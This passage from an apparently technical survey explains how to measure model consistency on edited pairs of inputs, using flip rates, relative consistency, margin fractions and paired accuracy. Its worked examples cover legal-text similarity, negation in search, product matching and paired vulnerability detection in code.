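In the extreme case, every chance is 0 or 1 and the model never flips, as happens when a model follows an overlap rule. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of their 68 models gave both members of a pair the same answer more often than independent guessing would.

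### Flips that happen by chance

Many language models pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change when the input doesn't. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases and compared its decisions. Two runs on the same case gave different decisions 8.7% of the time. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Taking the majority of five answers reduced the disagreement by 39% for the main model. Turning off random sampling eliminated disagreement for three of four models run on the researchers' own machines, but a model run on a company's servers still sometimes gave different decisions on the same case.

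Their analysis of such flips carries over to edited pairs. Let $p$ be the chance that the model answers "match" on an original and $q$ the chance that it does so on the edit. If the two answers are independent draws, then

$$\text{flip rate} = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first two terms on the right add up to the average rate at which the model would disagree with itself on unchanged inputs. The effect of the edit, $p - q$, adds only its square, whereas the rate of correct flips minus the rate of reversed flips equals $p - q$ exactly.

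Suppose an edit lowers the chance of "match" from 55% to 45%. The flip rate is then 50.5%, almost the same as the 50% that coin tosses would give. But 30.25% of the pairs are correct flips and 20.25% are reversed, a difference of 10 points. A tester who recorded only whether the answer changed would miss this real response to the edit. A tester could also mistake random variation for a response, because a flip rate of 20% may come entirely from random sampling. Ruling that out takes repeated runs and the controls that a later section describes.

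### Relative consistency

More accurate models have higher consistency even without special measures to keep their answers consistent. If a model gets 90% of the items right, its consistency must be at least 80%, while a model that gets 40% right can have a consistency of at most 40%. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) therefore proposed a second number, relative consistency, which compares a model's consistency with that of other models with the same accuracy.

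Suppose a test has $n$ pairs and the model gets $k$ of the $2n$ items right. Imagine scattering those $k$ right answers over the items at random. The probability that exactly $s$ pairs end up with both answers right is

$$P(s \mid k) = \frac{\binom{n}{s}\binom{n-s}{k-2s}\,2^{\,k-2s}}{\binom{2n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose $k$ items out of $2n$. In the numerator, the first factor counts the ways to choose the $s$ complete pairs. That leaves $k - 2s$ right answers, which must go to different pairs to avoid completing another one, and the second factor counts the ways to choose those pairs. Each of these answers can fall on either member of its pair, hence the power of 2. Relative consistency is the probability of getting $s$ complete pairs or fewer:

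$$RC = \sum_{t \le s} P(t \mid k).$$

If a model gets four answers right across three pairs, those right answers can be arranged in 15 ways. Twelve of these complete one pair and three complete two. A model that completes one pair has a relative consistency of 12/15, or 80%, even though one is the lowest number possible, so a high value means little in a test this small.

Johnson and Marasović illustrate the measure with two models on a test of 100 pairs:

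| | 65% accuracy | 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 200 | 130 | 150 |
| Complete pairs | 45 | 55 |
| Possible range of complete pairs | 30–65 | 50–75 |
| Average if scattered at random | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| Relative consistency | 93.0% | 37.1% |

The model with 75% accuracy is better for practical use because it is more accurate and more consistent. But Johnson and Marasović argue that if the two models represent two training methods, the method behind the less accurate model does more to encourage consistent answers.

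The values of 93.0% and 37.1% reflect small departures from random scattering. The first model has about three more complete pairs than random scattering would give, and the second has about one fewer. Relative consistency also depends heavily on the number of pairs in the test. With 1,000 pairs and the same accuracy and consistency, the two values would be above 99.9% and about 2%. Like a significance level, relative consistency indicates how surprising a result is under random scattering, not how large the effect is.

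Relative consistency can also rise because a model gets worse. On CondaQA, the dataset about negation, Johnson and Marasović compared two ways of training the same model. Consistency was 42.86% with both, but accuracy fell from 66.84% with the first to 66.33% with the second, while relative consistency rose from 17% to 30%. These percentages correspond to 196 pairs, so the second way of training produced only two fewer right answers.

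### Parsing and ROPES again

Johnson and Marasović also recalculated four of Gardner and colleagues' results. They averaged the accuracies on originals and edits:

| Dataset | Pairs | Mean accuracy | Consistency | Average if scattered at random | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | 30.5% | about 0% |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 97.8% |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 95.2% |
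| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 97.6% |

The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same consistency, but for different reasons. The ROPES model is often wrong, and its few right answers form slightly more complete pairs than they would if scattered at random. The parser is right more often but completes only 26 pairs, where random scattering would give about 46. This fits the earlier evidence that the parser tends to make the same choice for both versions of a sentence.

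The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic. If some pairs are easier than others, a model's right answers will cluster in the easy pairs, so it will get both members right more often than if its right answers were scattered at random. Suppose the model has the same chance $r$ of being right on each member of a pair, and $r$ varies between pairs. Its expected consistency is the average of $r^2$, which equals the square of the average $r$ plus the variance of $r$. A standard deviation of only 12 percentage points in $r$ would account for the whole excess on ROPES, so that model's 97.8% is weak evidence of any special tendency to be consistent.

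A difference in accuracy between originals and edits has the opposite effect and lowers relative consistency. The model with accuracies of 80% and 30% can have a consistency of at most 30%, because it gets only 30% of the edits right. Its mean accuracy is 55%, and scattering correct answers at random at that accuracy would also give a consistency of about 30%. Even at its maximum consistency, the model's relative consistency on a test of 100 pairs would therefore be only about 56%. This matters especially for shortcut tests, because a model that leans towards "match" usually does much better on one label than on the other.

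A simple alternative is to compare $c$ with the product $ab$, the consistency that independent errors would give. For the model with accuracies of 80% and 30%, $ab$ is 24%, so a consistency of 30% is clearly above it. For the parser, $ab$ is 29.8%, close to the 30.5% in the table, so the finding about the parser still holds. The comparison is uninformative when a model gets nearly all the originals right, because $c$ must then be close to $ab$. In that case, the accuracy on the edits is more useful.

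(A similarly named measure has a different meaning. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) asks whether models that solve a hard problem also solve an easier one, and its "relative consistency score" places a model's consistency between an upper and a lower bound. GPT-4 Turbo was 88.1% consistent on programming problems but had a relative score of only 34.8%.)

### Three labels

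Standard NLI has three labels, and a flip no longer means that both answers are right or both are wrong. If an edit changes the gold label from entailment to contradiction and the model's answers are "entailment" and "neutral", the answer has changed but only the original is right. If the model answers "neutral" both times, it is wrong twice without flipping. Let $h$ be the share of pairs on which the answer changes and exactly one answer is right, and $u$ the share on which the model gives the same wrong answer twice. The formula becomes

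$$\text{flip rate} = 2c + 1 - a - b + h - u.$$

With three labels, the limits on $c$ are the same as with two, but the chance levels differ. A model that guesses uniformly at random among three labels flips on 67% of pairs and gets both right on 11%. A flip rate of 60% is therefore below chance with three labels, but above the 50% chance level with two.

The gap between the flip rate and the correct flip rate is also harder to interpret, because it now includes answers that change in a sensible direction but to the wrong label. Testers can publish the full table of answers, or merge neutral and contradiction into non-entailment, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS. After merging, edits that change neutral to contradiction no longer change the label, so testers have to leave them out.

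### Sets with more than two members

Consistency falls as contrast sets grow, even if the model stays the same. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each item right will get every item right in 64% of pairs, 51% of sets of three and 26% of sets of six. Gardner and colleagues' model for BoolQ had a consistency of 59.0% on sets that averaged nearly six members, counting the original. Its accuracies would give only about 17% if errors were independent and sets were equal in size, so its errors were evidently concentrated in a minority of the sets. Their NLVR2 model had a consistency of 30.1% on sets of about three, close to the 28% that independent errors would give.

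The flip rate has the opposite problem, because a larger set gives random changes more chances to occur. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, work this out for bias tests that show a model the same profile under $k$ different names. If the model says "yes" at random with probability $\pi$, two answers differ with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$, but the chance that the whole set is not unanimous is

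$$1 - \pi^k - (1-\pi)^k.$$

For $\pi = 0.1$, that is 18% for a pair and 47% for a set of six. Morla and colleagues made a related mistake in an earlier draft. They compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial bias. The ratio would be about 2.25 even without bias.

Johnson and Marasović give a version of their formula for larger sets but generally advise against it. One well-handled pair can raise the score of the whole set and hide a failure on another edit. It is usually clearer to split a set into pairs, each with the original and one label-changing edit, and to report each type of edit separately. Pairs that share an original aren't independent, so five edits of one original carry less information than five pairs with different originals.

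### What to report

For a two-label test, the most useful results to publish are the numbers of pairs with each of the four outcomes, counted separately for edits from match to non-match and from non-match to match. Readers can then calculate every measure in this section. If there is room for only one measure, it should be the correct flip rate, since neither a fixed bias toward one label nor a tendency to reverse the answer can raise it much. The flip rate should be reported only alongside the correct flip rate.

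Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend reporting similar figures for code, along with the net score and an uncertainty interval. They also count unusable answers as a separate outcome. When they limited OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 1,024 tokens per answer, 19.3% of its outputs contained no verdict. Leaving out such pairs can inflate the score of a model that runs out of tokens on the hard ones, and counting a missing answer as "non-match" can record flips that the model never made.

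Testers should also state how many times they ran each item and how they combined the answers. The majority answer from three or five runs usually flips less often by chance than the answer from a single run, so flip rates from the two procedures aren't directly comparable.

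## Matching models that output a similarity score

Many matching models output a number, such as a similarity between 0 and 1, instead of a label. The user sets a threshold and counts scores above it as matches, so whether an edit flips the answer depends on the threshold as well as the model. If an edit lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90, the answer flips at a threshold of 0.92 but not at 0.80. A tester who can choose the threshold can produce almost any flip rate, so it is better to measure first how far the score moves.

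### The margin fraction

One check that needs no threshold is whether a text scores higher with an exact copy of itself than with its edited version. Baral ran this check on LexFlip, the set of edited French legal texts, and it revealed very little. Token Jaccard, which uses only shared words, ranked the copy first on 99.2% of items, and seven metrics that compare texts through a language model's numerical representations did so on every item. All these metrics automatically give an exact copy the top score, so they pass if the edit lowers the score even slightly.

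Baral therefore compares the drop with the range the metric actually uses. Let $m(a,b)$ be the score for texts $a$ and $b$, $s$ the original, $s'$ its edited version and $u$ an unrelated text of the same kind. Then

$$\text{margin fraction} = \frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}.$$

The margin fraction is 0 if the edit doesn't change the score, and 1 if the edited text scores the same as an unrelated text. It also equals the chance that the edit flips the answer if the threshold is picked at random between the scores for unrelated and identical texts.

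### What LexFlip found

The sentences in LexFlip come from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act and Highway Safety Code. Each of the 373 edits applies one of 12 rules, such as replacing "must" with "may", removing a negation, exchanging "insurer" and "insured", or multiplying an amount by ten. A grammar check removed edits that read badly. The token Jaccard similarity between the original and edited sentences averages 0.93 and is never below 0.75.

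Baral tested 13 scorers, including a language model prompted to act as a judge and an NLI model used in both directions. The two-way NLI score is the lower of two probabilities, that the original entails the other text and that the other text entails the original. These are average scores for six of the scorers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Scorer | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Copy ranked first | Margin fraction |
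|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way NLI | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 93.3% | 0.670 |
| Prompted judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 86.3% | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 99.2% | 0.079 |
| LaBSE (sentence embeddings) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 100% | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 100% | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 11.3% | 0.011 |

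Sentence embeddings represent each text as a single vector, while BERTScore pairs up the most similar tokens of the two texts. The seven metrics of these two kinds had margin fractions between 0.022 and 0.039, even lower than token Jaccard's.

Suppose a publisher uses BERTScore to approve simplified laws and puts the threshold halfway between the identical and unrelated averages, at about 0.60. The average edited sentence scores 0.982 and passes easily, although it changes the law. To reject it, the publisher would need a threshold above 0.982, which would probably also reject most correct simplifications, because harmless rewording lowers the score too. For two-way NLI the halfway point is about 0.40, and the average edited sentence falls below it. Any threshold between 0.265 and 0.784 would accept the average identical pair and reject the average edit. (Individual sentences vary around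 these averages, so no threshold gets every item right.)

The common check on identical pairs requires a score of at least 99%, which would have excluded the NLI model. The model reached that score on only 1.3% of items, and its average entailment probability for an identical pair was 0.78.

The judge's result depends heavily on its prompt. Baral's prompt set a ten-point scale and deducted one point for each legal error. Identical pairs averaged 10.00 and edited pairs 6.69. Where the judge failed to rank the copy first, it must have given the edited sentence a 10 too. Reversing a duty counts as only one error on this scale, so the penalty tends to be small. In a comparison of prompts, the margin fraction rose from 0.421 with the full scoring rules to 0.687 with a bare instruction, while repeating a run changed it by 0.002. With the right prompt, the judge can match two-way NLI.

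The direction of the edit also affected the judge's scores. The judge gave an average of 4.72 points to sentences in which "may" replaced "must" and 8.02 to those with the opposite change. With a pass mark of six, only the first average would flip the answer. Across all 13 scorers, removing a negation had the largest margin fraction, at 0.333, and exchanging insurer and insured had the smallest, at 0.035. The latter figure comes from only 14 edits, but it fits the earlier evidence that models have trouble with who does what to whom.

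The usual way to validate a metric, comparing its scores with human ratings, would not have exposed the problem. Baral also tested the scorers on 297 simplified insurance clauses that five law students had rated. The difference in length between original and simplification correlated with the ratings at 0.64, compared with 0.48 for the best of the embedding, BERTScore and NLI metrics. Raters deducted points for each error, and the most common error was leaving something out, which also makes a text shorter. A developer who chose between these metrics by correlation alone would have picked the one whose score barely changes when the legal meaning does.

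Baral points out several weaknesses in LexFlip. No lawyer checked that each edit changes the law. The NLI model may have succeeded partly because NLI training data contains many negations, opposites and changes of quantity. LexFlip also has no paraphrase control, so it doesn't show whether the NLI score would drop just as far after a harmless rewording.

The missing control matters because the margin fraction depends on the scale of the score. Baral expects a pure overlap measure to have a margin fraction near zero, and token Jaccard does. But if token Jaccard is raised to the 20th power, an edit with an overlap of 0.93 scores 0.23 and an unrelated text scores almost zero. The margin fraction is then about 0.77, higher than for two-way NLI, although the score still uses only shared words. Testing it on a paraphrase would reveal this, because the paraphrase would score even lower than the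 edit.

### The triplet test

Rizwan and colleagues build each item from an original sentence (the anchor), a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. In one item the anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake". The paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon", and the distractor has the child looking at the spoon and holding the cupcake. The anchor's token Jaccard is 0.55 with the paraphrase and 1.0 with the distractor, so a score based on overlap will be higher for the distractor.

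The model converts each sentence to a vector, and the test compares distances $D$ between the vectors. For $N$ items with anchor $a$, paraphrase $p$ and distractor $x$,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,p,x)} \mathbb{1}\big[D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,x),\, D(p,x)\}\big].$$

The model succeeds if it places the anchor and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third. A rate well below that suggests that the model places the distractor near the anchor because they share words. The test needs no threshold, and rescaling the distances, for example by raising them to a power, doesn't change the result.

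As mentioned in the first section, embedding models did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name but much worse when it changed an attribute or a relation. The results for names come from the CounterFact dataset. In an example from the paper, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The anchor shares three words with the paraphrase and only two with the distractor, so counting shared words gives the right answer. A model can therefore succeed on items like this one while still relying on the overlap shortcut.

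The results for attributes and relations come from image captions like the one about the cupcake. One distractor changes open pizza boxes to closed ones, and another moves a parked motorcycle from inside a building to outside. On captions, the models also did best when the distractor changed the main object. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training rewards these models for using the easiest difference between texts, which is often a name or an object.

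They found a similar weakness in metrics that score summaries. For each news article, they compared a correct summary with a machine-written text that had high word overlap but wasn't a summary. BERTScore rated the second text at least as highly as the correct summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

### Negation in search

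A search engine also scores pairs of texts, a query and a document, but it uses the scores to rank documents, so an edit matters if it changes their order. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests this with 2,556 pairs of documents that differ in a negation. The two documents in one pair share most of a paragraph about nickel coins. In one version, steel replaced nickel everywhere except in the United States and Canada, and in the other it replaced nickel there too. Crowd workers wrote one query for each version, such as "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?"

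In early trials, the workers tended to use words that occurred in only one of the two documents, so a model could have found the right document by matching those words. Weller and colleagues therefore banned such words from the queries. This keeps each query's word overlap with the two documents nearly equal, apart from partial matches such as "version" and "versions".

A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct document first for both queries. This paired accuracy is the correct flip rate applied to rankings, and random ordering gives 25%. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models. The table shows the best paired accuracy for each type of model in the two studies:

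| Type of model | How it compares texts | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Counts shared words, giving rare ones more weight | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Bi-encoder | Makes one vector for the query and one for the document | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| Late interaction | Makes a vector for each token and matches the closest ones | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| Cross-encoder | Processes query and document together | 50.6% | 65.2% |
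| Prompted language model | Receives the query and both documents, then orders them | – | 77.3% |

Three people each ranked ten sampled pairs without an error. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77.3% and GPT-4o scored 70.1%. Some of the pairs the models got wrong also require knowledge of the world. For example, both models failed on a query that depended on whether an "informal" exhibition counts as officially organised.

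Most models scored below 25% because they ranked the same document first for both queries. It is easy to see why a bi-encoder does this. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the document vectors and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the query vectors. If the score is a dot product, the model ranks the first document higher for query $q$ when

$$q \cdot (d_1 - d_2) > 0.$$

Weller and colleagues found that the two documents' vectors were nearly identical, so the difference $d_1 - d_2$ is small. The model can still order the documents correctly, because the order depends only on the sign of the difference between their scores. But if the query vectors $q_1$ and $q_2$ are also nearly identical, that sign is usually the same for both queries, and the order doesn't change.

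The small difference between the queries carries some information about the negation. *NSFL* (2026) describes a method that replaces the score of the negated query $q_2$ with $2S(q_2,d) - S(q_1,d)$, where $q_1$ is the query without the negation. This doubles the effect of the negation on the score. Paired accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points. Extra random flips could also raise a very low paired accuracy, but they would leave single-query accuracy about the same on average. Single-query accuracy rose by 7 to 10.5 points. The method needs $q_1$, which a search engine wouldn't normally have.

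Van den Elsen and colleagues criticise NevIR for measuring only the order of two documents, when a search engine has to rank many. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed the NevIR pairs among other search results and found that a ranker can order more pairs correctly yet place the correct document much lower overall. A standard combination of three search methods ranked the correct document above its pair for 52.3% of queries and placed it fourth on average. A ranker trained only on the pairs ordered them correctly for 56.6% of queries but placed the correct document 92nd on average, far too low for most users to see it.

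Regrading the top 20 results with the language model Qwen3 14B improved both measures. It ranked the correct document above the other one in the pair for 77.5% of queries, with a paired accuracy of 59.0% and an average rank of about three. But Qwen3 gave only whole-number grades from 0 to 4, and for 27% of queries both documents in the pair got the same grade, usually a 4. These ties were ordered by the earlier ranking, which was right only 49% of the time. Where the grades differed, the order was right 92% of the time. When Bian and colleagues had Qwen3 grade only the two documents and counted ties as errors, paired accuracy was 48.2%. The 59.0% and 48.2% figures come from separate runs, but how a tester counts ties clearly affects the result.

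*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used about 63,000 pairs in which a language model had edited a document to contradict one of its claims. When the edit changed less than 2% of the characters, BM25, a word-counting method similar to TF-IDF, scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two embedding models did so in 58% and 56%. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 is better at distinguishing a document from its contradiction.

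That conclusion needs care because BM25 uses only word counts and document length, so it can only react to changes in these, such as a lost query word or an added "not" that makes the document longer. The queries also describe a general topic instead of asking for one of the two claims, and the benchmark counts both documents as relevant, so neither order is wrong. Equal preference therefore doesn't show that a model would fail when the query asks for one claim. NevIR's queries do ask for one claim, and word counting was the worst method it tested.

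### Hard cases in record matching

Online shops often sell products whose descriptions are almost the same. *WDC Products* (Peeters, Der and Bizer, 2023) uses such products in a record-matching test built from real offers by 3,259 shops. The test has three levels of difficulty, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the 500 products have at least four very similar products in the set. Each level has 500 matching pairs of offers and 4,000 non-matching pairs.

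The scores below are F1, in percent, for matchers trained on a medium-sized training set and tested on products that also occurred in training:

| Matcher | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using only the words that both offers contain | 58.0 | 58.1 | 52.7 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 78.6 | 72.2 |
| Ditto, a matcher based on RoBERTa | 83.4 | 79.2 | 74.1 |
| R-SupCon, RoBERTa with extra training to group offers by product | 87.5 | 81.9 | 80.0 |

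RoBERTa's precision fell from 83% at the easiest level to 67% at the hardest, and its recall fell from 84% to 79%. False matches rose from about 83 to 198 pairs, and missed matches from about 80 to 105. So most of the added errors were pairs of different products that the model labeled as matches, as we would expect if it relied on shared words.

But these hard cases are not edited pairs. A similar non-match consists of two real offers, usually from different shops. They may differ in wording, price and level of detail as well as in the product, so an error can't be traced to one decisive detail. The harder levels also contain more matching pairs with dissimilar descriptions, so word overlap changes for matches and non-matches at once. The 80% version isn't an edited form of the 20% version either, because each level has its own selection of products. Peeters and colleagues estimate that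 about 4% of the labels are wrong.

Because the product selections differ, even a rise in scores is hard to interpret. *BEACON* (Pulsone, Shraga and Goren, 2026) tested Jellyfish, a language model trained for data-cleaning tasks, on versions in which half the products were new. Jellyfish scored 0.682 at the 20% level, 0.691 at 50% and 0.638 at 80%. The paper suggests that language models may handle hard cases better, but the rise of 0.009 between the 20% and 50% levels could easily come from the choice of products.

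A tester could change the correct label by editing one detail in a record. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026) point out in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* that two products can differ only in "128GB" versus "256GB", and that embeddings tend to blur such differences. To keep the shared words the same after the edit, the other record must express the detail differently. In one of their examples, "Sony PS5 Base Console, 1TB Storage" matches "PlayStation 5 Standard Edition 1000GB" but not "PlayStation 4 Standard Edition 1000GB". The first record shares no words with either of the others, so a rule that counts shared words gives the same answer both times.

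## Classifying single inputs: vulnerable code and harmful memes

Edited pairs can also test models that classify a single input, such as code that may have a security flaw or a meme that may be harmful. Pair overlap doesn't apply here because each input has no second text to compare. The edit changes the input's class but keeps most of its content, and the similarity between the original and edited versions measures only the size of the edit.

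The suspected shortcut is also different. A model may classify an input by its general content or style, for example by flagging any code that handles memory or any meme that mentions religion. Two versions that differ in one line have almost the same content and style, so a model that relies on them will give both versions the same answer.

### How a security fix supplies an edited pair

When programmers fix a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, the project's history keeps the vulnerable and patched versions of the function, which form an edited pair. *PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) describes a fix to the Linux kernel that adds just one condition to stop a function from working on objects the system has already discarded. In 45% of the paper's test pairs, the fix changes only one or two lines.

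The labels are less reliable, because a fix often changes functions that were not flawed. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in an earlier set of pairs and found that only 36% of the labels were right. For their own dataset, PrimeVul, they used stricter rules, such as accepting a function only if the fix changed no other function. Between 86% and 92% of the PrimeVul labels they checked were right.

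PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions written in C or C++. Its test set includes 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text.

### The first results on PrimeVul

Code models had looked promising in earlier tests. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul, an older dataset, but only 3% on PrimeVul. BigVul's labels were much less accurate than PrimeVul's, and about 13% of its test functions were exact copies of training functions.

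The paired test sorts results into the four outcomes described earlier: both right, both flagged, both cleared and reversed. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk's summary of the 2024 results, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models cleared both versions in 84–88% of pairs and got both right in only 1.6–3.0%. The training data probably encouraged this, because about 97% of PrimeVul's functions are benign and a model that clears nearly everything makes few errors in training.

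OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% of pairs right. Some newer fine-tuned models have also improved on the first results. *MiST* (2026) reports correct flip rates between 2.8% and 18.2% for 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models fine-tuned on PrimeVul.

### Scores that mostly measure how often a model raises a flag

Published scores for similar models vary widely. To find out why, Cichoń and Dmitruk kept the models' answers fixed and changed the scoring method. They used five public sets of pairs and their own pooled set of 5,705 pairs. For 1,541 of the pooled pairs, someone had reproduced the flaw by running the code.

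Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took all six tests, with 1,000 pairs from the pooled set and up to 200 from each public one. Another 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, took only the pooled test. Each model received one function at a time and had to begin its answer with a verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran every function three times and took the majority verdict. These are the results for the seven models on the pooled set, in percent:

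| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 60.8 |

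GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, although it got both versions right in only 11% of pairs. It flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, and its F1 is about what a program would get by flagging everything. Qwen3-Coder got nearly as many pairs right but has the lowest F1, because it flagged fewer versions.

The same pattern appears across all 42 combinations of model and test. F1 has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flags both versions. Its rank correlation with the correct flip rate is only 0.16, which is not clearly different from zero. In none of the six tests did the model with the highest F1 also have the highest correct flip rate. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that a score based on single functions measures how often a model flags code more than it measures the model's ability.

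Other choices mattered less. Using a language model instead of a fixed rule to read the verdicts changed the correct flip rate by a median of 0.1 points, though by up to 17 points for individual models. Raising GPT-5.2's token limit from 1,024 to 32,768 added about two points, which could be due to chance. Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, so they don't know how much its wording matters.

Their conclusion applies most directly to tests in which every benign function is the patched version of a vulnerable one. In an ordinary test, most benign functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones, and a model can do well by recognising risky kinds of code. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on single PrimeVul functions, and the best two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, scored 69.5% and 67.3%. Recognising risky code may help reviewers decide what to inspect first, but these scores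 don't show whether either model would notice that a flaw had been fixed.

### The 64% result and newer systems

*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a system called Phoenix that does far better on PrimeVul's 435 pairs, getting 64% of them right. Phoenix divides the work among language-model agents. The first extracts the code that bears on a possible flaw, the second writes a specification of what secure code must do there, and the third checks the function against the specification.

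The comparison with other systems depends on where the specifications come from. Wang and Huang say they encode the requirements that distinguish the vulnerable code from the patched code. If the agent needs the fix or a description of the flaw to write the specifications, then Phoenix uses information that a model given only the function lacks. The 64% would then show that a model can check code against a known requirement, which is easier than discovering the requirement.

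Other multi-step systems have scored much lower. VulTrial, which stages a mock trial between four GPT-4o agents, got 18.6% of the PrimeVul pairs right, and *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) found scores of 8–11% for earlier methods that use language models. Results also vary with the underlying model. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026), Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues re-ran six systems that look up information about known vulnerabilities and found that the published results did not carry over to open models.

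There appear to be no published pair scores for the leading models of late 2026, and low scores for older models don't show that AI can't find vulnerabilities. *Code-Augur* reports that autonomous auditing agents are now finding critical software flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Unlike the models in these paired tests, such agents can look well beyond a single function.

### Pairs from unseen vulnerabilities

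A model may also recognise a particular flaw from its training data. Fixing one flaw can mean changing several functions, so a random split of the pairs can put some of that flaw's functions in the training set and others in the test set.

Lu and colleagues checked how much this matters for PatchCon, a small model that they trained on pairs from the Linux kernel. The training penalises PatchCon for representing a vulnerable function and its patched version too similarly. They compared it with DELTA, another method trained on such pairs, and with CodeBERT, the model from which they built PatchCon, fine-tuned in the usual way. The last three columns show correct flip rates:

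| Test pairs | Number | PatchCon | DELTA | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 432 | 32.6% | 20.6% | 4.9% |
| Same flaw also in training | 271 | 37.3% | 23.2% | 5.5% |
| Flaw not seen in development | 154 | 24.0% | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Flaws disclosed in May 2025 | 111 | 16.2% | 12.6% | 4.5% |

The last row shows results from a separate test on flaws disclosed more than a year after the newest one in the training data. PatchCon's correct flip rate on this test is half its overall rate, but still the highest of the models tested. Lu and colleagues suggest that PatchCon generalizes to new flaws better than the other models do, though they warn that 111 pairs is a small sample.

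The reversed flips weaken that claim. On the new flaws, PatchCon got 18 pairs right and reversed 12, a split that could easily arise by chance. DELTA got 14 right and reversed two, a margin of 12 pairs compared with PatchCon's six. PatchCon changes its answer more often on new flaws, but there is little evidence that it does so for the right reason.

Ordinary accuracy shows only a small part of the difference between the models. On the main test, PatchCon's accuracy was 60% and CodeBERT's was 52%, but PatchCon got nearly seven times as many pairs right.

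### Does the function contain the answer?

Some of these errors may be due to missing context rather than the model. Suppose a function copies data into a fixed amount of space without checking that the data will fit. The function is safe if every part of the program that calls it checks the size first, but an attacker may be able to exploit it if one caller doesn't. A model that receives only the function can't distinguish these cases.

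Real datasets contain such cases. Ding and colleagues found flaws spread across several functions, including race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of different operations. Their reviewers could not tell from one function alone whether it was vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk acknowledge that some of their pairs can't be classified from the function alone. They also didn't measure how well people do on the pairs, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

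The patched version can also be ambiguous, because its label means that programmers fixed one flaw, but the function may have others. According to the labels, Phoenix wrongly flagged 97 patched functions, but Wang and Huang judged that 17 of these flags pointed to genuine security concerns. A model that flags both versions may therefore sometimes be right.

To test whether the function text still contains usable information, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing the text. On 564 pairs whose two versions had nearly the same length, the classifier typically scored the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time. For the six models examined most closely, the verdicts ranked the two versions correctly only 50–57% of the time, counting ties as half. So the activations contain a difference that the verdicts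 mostly don't reflect.

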